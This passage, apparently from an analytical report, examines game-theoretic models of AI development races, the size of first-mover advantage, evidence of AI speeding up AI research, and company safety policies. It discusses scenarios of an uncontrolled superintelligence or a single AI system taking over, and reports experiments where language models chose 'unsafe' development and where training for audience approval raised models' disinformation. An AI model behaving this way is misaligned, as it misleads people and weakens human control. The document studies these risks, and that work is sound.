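| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either one |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing |

The example's unit of time is arbitrary. If it is thirty years, firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of about 1.7 percent a year, and racing stops being stable at about 3.3 percent a year. It would take a higher hazard to stop firms that earned more from their own progress.

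The higher cutoff contains α instead of α − β because it applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Such a firm suffers from the rival's progress whether or not it slows down, so by slowing down it would give up the full benefit of its own progress. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is only slightly ahead. If it slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, then races again, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. If the hazard were above the higher cutoff, the leader would gain more from the safe interval than it would lose by giving up its lead.

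In this model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down because the danger depends on the most advanced system, which the leader owns. A firm that is level with its rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival then becomes the leader. The distance between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which both would prefer to pace but could still get stuck in a race.

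Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee that firms will start pacing. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, even under a strategy that would lead to pacing if the gap were smaller. This is because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster and firms are more patient. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities.

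Fudenberg and Koh vary the likelihood of a disaster but not its severity. In their model, a firm loses only its future profits, whether the disaster bankrupts the industry or kills everyone. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted what the rest of society would lose.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

So far, we have assumed that each firm can see what its rival is doing. If new capabilities stay hidden for a period L before deployment, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. If the lag is one year and the pacing firm moves at half speed, that lead equals six months of progress at full speed. The rival can respond by racing, but both firms then move equally fast, so the lead never closes.

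The lag that firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.61 time units, or about 18 years if a unit is thirty years. At a hazard of 0.55, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about 15 months. Above the higher cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. This analysis of lags uses a weaker test of stability, under which a mutual race is also always possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research.

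*Racing to Ruin* studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, so stopping ends further danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. In one of the paper's examples, this happens only when the news takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to arrive as a disaster would, so even fairly poor monitoring can prevent this outcome.

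That example assumes that each firm trusts the other to be rational, but if a firm suspects that its rival may never stop, faster news can do harm. Suppose each thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. When news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive, rational firms can agree on a date and both stop, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, each prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither does. Below 0.6, a rational firm does better by stopping first, because a rational rival will quickly follow. A moderate improvement in transparency could therefore undo an agreement to stop, even though a larger improvement would lead rational firms to stop.

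### Sharing the prize, liability and warning shots

Dividing the prize more equally encourages restraint in all of these models. In the RAND example, raising the loser's payoff from 0 to 5 halves the gain from accelerating, so an expected loss of 2 is enough to make restraint stable. Roussel and colleagues' lower threshold falls from about 1.6 to 0.8 if the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 percent. In an example from *Racing to Ruin*, firms whose market shares depend on their technology may continue until the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent. If they split the market evenly whatever happens, they stop at 22 percent.

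Tan calculates what share of the profits the loser must receive for rivals to wait as long as someone who counted both sides' losses would. That share is (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), or 48 percent in the earlier example. It rises towards half as the disaster gets worse, so a promise to share a tenth of the profits would do little about an existential risk.

Tan proposes a form of liability in which a developer hands a large deposit to an independent custodian before deploying, and loses it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The developer has to hand over the money in advance because nobody could collect damages after extinction. Only the leader would lose a deposit, so the penalty doesn't cancel out as a shared danger does. Tan finds that the deposit would have to be twice what each rival would lose from ruin, or 200 in the example, because ruin would hit both. Tan admits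 that nobody could post such a sum for the end of the world, and treats the figure as a target for lesser disasters. Even a deposit of 50 would raise the threshold value for rushing from 1.1 to 6.7.

In the calculation, the leader loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal as Tan describes it, a developer loses the deposit after any uncertified deployment. If that loss were certain, a deposit of 20 would have the same effect as 200 does in the calculation. The harder problem is finding an authority that both rivals obey. Two companies in one country have one, but the United States and China don't. A rival that expects to win everything might also decide that winning is worth losing the deposit.

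Tan argues that inspection can either slow a race or speed it up. Proof that a rival is years from AGI lets the leader take its time, but proof that the leader is about to finish may lead the laggard to rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspection with sharing the prize. Abraham and colleagues worry more about what happens without inspection. A country that can't check its rival's pace has to guess, and if it guesses that the rival is accelerating, it accelerates too.

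Tan doubts that a warning shot would slow the race. People might conclude that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but that shared loss cancels out of each developer's decision about whether to race. Developers who trust their own safety work more than their rivals' would hurry even more. In Tan's model, a warning shot helps only if it frightens governments into imposing liability or dividing the prize.

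This is too pessimistic if the accident also changes people's view of how likely ruin is. In the opening example, raising the chance of ruin from 10 to 50 percent cuts the advantage of deploying before a rival from 9 to 5, because the winner gets no prize if ruin follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was above the higher cutoff would make racing unstable. In the RAND model, the accident could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where restraint is possible, but two countries that were already racing would still have to find a way to stop together. Abraham and colleagues also mention that small accidents might provoke a public backlash that stalls the hastier developer, so that haste no longer improves its odds.

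### The assumptions that divide the models

Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the contest ends when somebody deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning, and each can respond to what the other does. Assumptions about the prize and about responses tend to go together, because a rival that has lost everything can't punish the winner. The threat to race later keeps firms pacing themselves when the hazard is intermediate, but only while neither side expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage before the other can react.

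Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whether the firms race or stand still. But if safety researchers need access to the newest systems, or if companies cut their safety teams when growth slows, the speed of safety progress, g, would fall during a slowdown. With a constant hazard of 0.9, cutting g from a half to a twentieth of full speed would raise the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.95, leaving racing as the only stable outcome.

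Finally, developers and governments have to believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that they increasingly do, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government thinks it would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. Company leaders have been more explicit. According to the August 2026 forum post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, which would be enough for mutual restraint if they also thought ruin nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more than that.

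Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way. Suppose instead that one developer in the opening example puts the chance of ruin at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. The sceptic expects to gain 8.9 by deploying, even if its rival waits and it could remove the danger altogether by waiting too. The worried developer can work this out, so it expects the sceptic to deploy regardless of its own choice. This puts the worried developer back in the top row of the table, where it has a reason to deploy first.

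## How large is the advantage of being first?

In Tan's model, rivals rush because the loser gets almost nothing. Scenarios in which one government, company or AI system comes to rule the world depend on a lead big enough to beat everybody else, and so does the argument for attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds. If coming second is only somewhat worse than coming first, all three arguments are weaker, because developers have less reason to cut safety, a lone AI system has to contend with strong rivals, and a government gains little by going to war to avoid second place.

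The slower pathways depend much less on how large the advantage of being first is. Firms can hand their work over to AI even if none of them wins the race, and mass misuse gets easier if latecomers catch up quickly, because more people then have dangerous systems.

### How a one-year lead could become a hundred-year lead

Suppose one developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival, and AI then speeds up research so much that a year brings as much progress as a century does now. A rival that stays a year behind would be a hundred years behind by today's standards, roughly like an army of 1926 facing one of 2026. This is how a single system could get far ahead of the rest in the soft takeoff scenario, even in a world already full of advanced AI.

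But the rival may not stay a year behind. It trails by a year because it needs that long to copy or rediscover what the leader knows, and AI could speed that up too. If progress and catching up both become a hundred times as fast, the rival trails by less than four days. Those four days bring a year's worth of today's progress, which is exactly what the lead was worth at the start. In general, a lead of L years is worth

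L × (speed-up of progress) / (speed-up of catching up)

years of today's progress. If catching up becomes only ten times as fast, the rival trails by about five weeks and the lead is worth ten years.

Research will probably speed up more than catching up does, because catching up depends partly on people and institutions. Engineers have to change employers, and companies have to raise money and get permission to build. A faster takeoff therefore makes a single winner more likely, though it is very hard to say by how much.

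The leader also has to use its lead before it runs out. A developer whose rival trails by five weeks has each new invention to itself for five weeks. That might be long enough for a devastating cyberattack, but not for building a huge fleet of drones, unless manufacturing has sped up as well.

### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts by what they expect advanced AI to do to the balance of power:

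- Dominance. The first to build superintelligence can overpower everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive.
- Extinction. Superintelligence would be just as powerful, but nobody could control it, so its developer would win nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the risk, holds this view.
- Replacement. AI takes over much of the work that people do, but states and economies carry on in recognisable form. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the clearest example.

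Many people don't fit neatly into one group. Dario Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and described a future in which AI cures most diseases while ordinary politics continues. Amadori and colleagues find all three doctrines in his statements. They worry that some governments will treat AI as a contest they must win while others treat it as an ordinary technology that needs no special diplomacy.

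Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how powerful the technology will be, so evidence of rapid progress supports both. They disagree about whether the winner can control what it has built. A government that accepted the extinction doctrine would have no selfish reason to race, even if it thought others saw a large prize in winning.

The dominance doctrine relies mainly on AI that automates AI research. In the argument Amadori and colleagues describe, progress then compounds, and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Whether this is true depends on how progress compounds. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, without copying each other, and the first tenfold improvement in capability takes each of them a year. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's each time the leader completes a tenfold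 improvement.

| Each tenfold improvement takes | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 178 |
| As long as the one before | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Twice as long as the one before | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

When every improvement takes the same time, growth is exponential. The leader gets further ahead in absolute terms but remains 3.2 times as capable as its rival, which still reaches every level six months later. The leader's relative advantage grows only if improvements come faster and faster. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say that a durable lead from self-improving AI would need exponential growth, which they doubt will happen because returns usually diminish. By this calculation, a durable lead would need growth that is faster than exponential.

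### How rivals catch up

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage. A developer at level 30 might easily defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. It would then need a very large lead, and they give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to get:

- Moving the frontier forward may cost more than following it, if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns.
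- A state could steal the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and getting to level 4 or 5 would probably take far longer than a few months.
- A rival that expected to lose everything might sabotage the leader's data centres.
- Very rapid self-improvement makes it harder for the developer to stay in control, and an advantage held by a system that nobody controls is no use to the developer.

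The last of these reasons is a problem for the dominance doctrine, because the conditions that would produce the largest lead are also the ones in which the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI.

Arbel and Tokson add examples of knowledge spreading to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts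 and more than 16 million exchanges.

So a leader that races ahead can also speed up its rivals' progress. Some other technologies are harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson point out that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, enormous investment and unwritten know-how. AI developers need the chips those machines make, so a country could have a lasting lead in hardware even if its ideas leaked within months.

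Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to a government's choice of whether to race a rival. On the usual view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its many dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

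With these payoffs, though, a government still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. Doubts about the prize therefore aren't enough, and the argument also needs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing provokes the rival to race. If it always did, a racing government would get 1. A government that held back would do better than that as long as the chance of its rival racing anyway was below two thirds. (They intend the numbers to show only which outcomes are better, so the two thirds is just an illustration.)

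### From better AI to more power

A developer could have far better AI than anyone else and still gain little from it for years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, which is slow. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

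Their argument applies even if AI research becomes extremely fast. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but they still have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of improvement and testing on real roads. Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo, but both eventually left the business.

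If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a rival that trails by a few months loses little, because it can catch up long before the leader has transformed its economy. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI will diffuse slowly and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress.

The two sides partly have different routes to power in mind. A developer can use its model to help design the next one without waiting for customers to reorganise their offices. It could therefore improve its AI enormously while the outside economy barely changed, then use it for hacking, which requires no new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this possibility mainly because they doubt that AI will be much more capable than people assisted by AI. They also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, although the fear of a decisive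 strategic advantage is largely a fear of military defeat.

Armies might adopt AI faster than hospitals do. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordering the military to integrate AI on the grounds that "speed wins", and note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can choose and destroy targets without human permission. But they doubt that advanced AI could reliably disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks. A state wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage if its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

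Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could test their view. They expect AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in such tasks, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. An AI system that clearly and repeatedly beat teams of good forecasters would count against their view.

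### The pace of AI research in late 2026

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has become much stronger. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. They found that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

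METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of this and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

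The acceleration is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of the harder coding jobs needed to run finished models. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

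The size of the advantage depends on whether the acceleration will sustain itself, as in the top row of the table. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The second step is the doubtful one, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Research has already become about twice as fast without running short of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about this limit, but a shortage could still come later.

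Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Because this extrapolation relies on METR's estimate for one company, it doesn't independently confirm that estimate.

Faster research also doesn't widen a lead if everyone gets the same speed-up. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI heavily in their research, and competitors can buy access to their public models. The leader extends its lead only if its unreleased models are much more useful for research than the ones it sells.

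### How far behind the followers are

Leads among AI developers have been short so far. In an early pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. That had not happened by May 2026, when Arbel and Tokson observed that the companies were changing places on the leaderboards every month.

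The advantage of being first could grow even if followers catch up faster. DeepSeek took four months to match o1. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast, and that a follower would need only three months to match a similar breakthrough. Those three months would bring as much progress as six months did at the old pace, so the lead, measured in progress, would be 50 percent larger.

Leaderboards also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, so followers may be further behind than they appear.

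### How much of the extra work reaches anyone

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, while its effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. Software should be an easy case for rapid diffusion, because it needs no factories and costs almost nothing to distribute. But writing code is only one stage of making a product, and people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it.

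Models have become much better at writing code since then, but those other stages could still limit their economic effect. The stages matter less for research inside an AI company, because the company can use the results itself without having to sell them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of the normal-technology view from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses slow diffusion to support its argument about jobs. Its argument about misuse rests on society's resilience instead, so slow adoption is no reason to be relaxed about misuse.

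### What would point to a large or a small prize

The evidence so far is consistent with an advantage that is modest now but might become very large. Rivals have stayed close to the leader, and the economy has absorbed AI slowly. But AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the dominance doctrine depends on that acceleration.

| What to watch | Would point to a large prize | Would point to a small prize |
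|---|---|---|
| AI research with a fixed amount of computing power | Each improvement comes sooner than the one before | The speed-up levels off as experiments run short of computing power |
| How long rivals take to catch up | The delay stays the same or grows while progress speeds up | The delay shrinks at least as fast as progress speeds up |
| Theft and distillation | Companies learn to prevent both | Close copies keep appearing within months |
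| Unreleased models | The leader's research pulls away from that of rivals who use public models | Everyone's research speeds up by about the same amount |
| Putting new models to use | Armies and factories benefit within weeks | Testing, construction and retraining still take years |

Developers could also test whether small leads matter by having each new model attack systems defended by its predecessor in simulated cyberattacks. If the older model usually kept the newer one out, a rival a few months behind could probably defend itself, at least against cyberattacks. If the newer model nearly always got in, even a three-month lead might be a large advantage.

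## How do people and firms behave when safety costs them ground?

The models of AI races described so far assume that developers work out their own interests and act on them. Real people might be more careful or more reckless than that, or might just copy their competitors. Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 tested people and language models in the same simplified race, and the conduct of AI companies provides further evidence.

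### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In the end 340 of them completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. Players also earned a few points in every round:

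| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Once the race was over, only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

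Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average. Two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. So always choosing unsafe leaves both players worse off unless the maximum risk is low. But even when it is 90 percent, a player who chooses unsafe just once against a rival who is always safe can expect 99 points, because that one round wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

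Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected behavior to differ between the two higher levels, since going from 60 to 90 percent cut the value of everyone choosing the unsafe option by three quarters. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict who would choose it, but those attitudes didn't.

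The best predictor of whether a player chose the unsafe option was the rival's previous move. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time did so about 65 to 70 percent of the time after the rival chose it. But in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was only about half as large and just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs who were reckless from the start.

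The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step behind raised a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. Players who expected to lose also had nothing to fear from a setback, so those who took risks when behind may simply have been calculating their odds. In a real AI race, by contrast, a disaster could also harm the developer that is behind.

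Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the recklessness came from competition. Nobody outside the race could get hurt, and the most a player could lose was a few pounds. A laboratory's decisions pass through engineers, lawyers and a board, with billions of dollars at stake. I don't expect the 56 percent figure to carry over to a laboratory, but the tendency to answer recklessness with recklessness might carry over, since it keeps two countries stuck in a race in the RAND model.

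### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. For five of the models, they also give the rates at each level of maximum risk:

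| Share of unsafe choices | Risk up to 10% | Risk up to 60% | Risk up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

A mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time, from the lowest risk to the highest. None of the results in the table are close to these rates. Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

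The models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven typical patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted no pattern, and the rival's last move hardly helped to predict its choices. If a thousand companies left such decisions to people, some would be cautious, but if they all used copies of one model, perhaps none or all would be.

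When Pham and colleagues changed the company executive described in the models' instructions from the most cautious of six types to the boldest, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had a less clear effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. This is a poor test of whether races with more competitors are more dangerous, because the points available in each round also changed with the number of players.

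It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The game also had the models choose between two options, one labelled "unsafe", and an AI agent doing research in a real laboratory won't face such an explicit choice.

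### Models trained to win

In both experiments, somebody knowingly picks the unsafe option. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines how a system might become less honest without anyone choosing that. Two small open-weight models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. Another model, playing an audience of 20 different people, picked the version it preferred from each pair, and training then made each writing model more likely to produce text like the winners. A separate model checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

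Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stick to the truth. The most striking increase was in one model's social-media posts, where disinformation rose by 189 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. But dishonesty and success did not always rise together. The other model also got better at winning attention, yet its disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Under one training method, misleading claims in a model's sales pitches rose by more than half while its sales barely improved.

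The gains extended beyond the simulated audience. When real people compared pitches one of the models wrote before and after training, they preferred the later version 56 percent of the time.

El and Zou describe this as an effect of market competition, but the training only compared two drafts by the same model, and no rival adapted to it. A monopolist that trained its model on sales figures could get the same result. Competition would matter because it would make firms more willing to train models this way and slower to stop when they noticed the side effects. A real company could also penalise the falsehoods it found, much as people do in Christiano's patching scenario. The experiment resembles advertising work more than a decision about catastrophic risk.

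### What the companies say they will do about careless rivals

The leading companies have written down how they would manage the most serious risks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

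If OpenAI kept to those conditions, a careless rival could lead it to lower its safeguards towards the rival's level, but not below it. The condition about overall risk is the easiest to argue around. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a company can say that its release adds little risk. Much the same reasoning makes the shared danger cancel out in Tan's model.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

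Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Firstpost reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

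| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, delaying as needed |
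| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close competitor with poor safeguards, the case most race models are about. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

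The gap may soon matter. METR's central estimate for October is that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. That is close to the policy's threshold, although meeting it also depends on whether the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. With rivals only months behind, Anthropic could easily have a highly capable model and no commitment that applies.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up in February. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A critic in the comments replied that employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that making an unconditional policy conditional was a massive change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy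 v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

I think the critics have the stronger argument. A promise to pause is useful mainly because rivals and the public can rely on it when it becomes hard to keep. If the company can withdraw the promise once competition intensifies, they can rely on it only while no competitor is close.

Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning. In February 2025, it called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says the social value of certain protections is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". These passages explain why DeepMind wants others to act too, but don't say it would relax anything if they didn't.

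A company that stays careful as long as its rivals do resembles a player who starts safe and then copies the other side. But players in the experiment saw their rival's move after every round. Companies can read one another's frameworks, but they can't see whether a rival skipped a test on a model it uses only internally.

### When companies have held back

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release in April 2026 because it could be used to attack other people's software. This is the clearest case of a company holding back on its own before a disaster, and Anthropic gave up sales to do it. But if criminals had used Mythos to break into banks, Anthropic would have taken much of the blame, so a purely selfish company might have made the same choice.

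OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July breach forced the company to pause training its models and was the first he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. So an incident can slow a developer down even when no law requires it to, which we would not expect from Tan's model. The effect was limited, since by 18 August OpenAI was already discussing an upcoming system, Astra, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

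Companies publicise their restraint, but outsiders don't hear about the tests they skip. Some restraint may also go unseen, because a company might quietly decide not to train a model it considers dangerous. I would be wary of drawing a firm rule from only two well-known cases. Still, in both cases the company held back a product or stopped for a time, and neither company halted indefinitely while competitors caught up.

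### Calls to slow down together

Companies go much further in what they say about slowing down together. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have also supported pacing.

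A company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown that applies to everyone. A company that would honor the agreement has reason to sign it, but so does one that hopes to carry on secretly while its rivals slow down. Observers could tell the two apart only once an agreement was in force, with some way to check on its members.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June, makes a more specific proposal. Independent testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei adds that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI starts to look more like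 nuclear material than an aeroplane.

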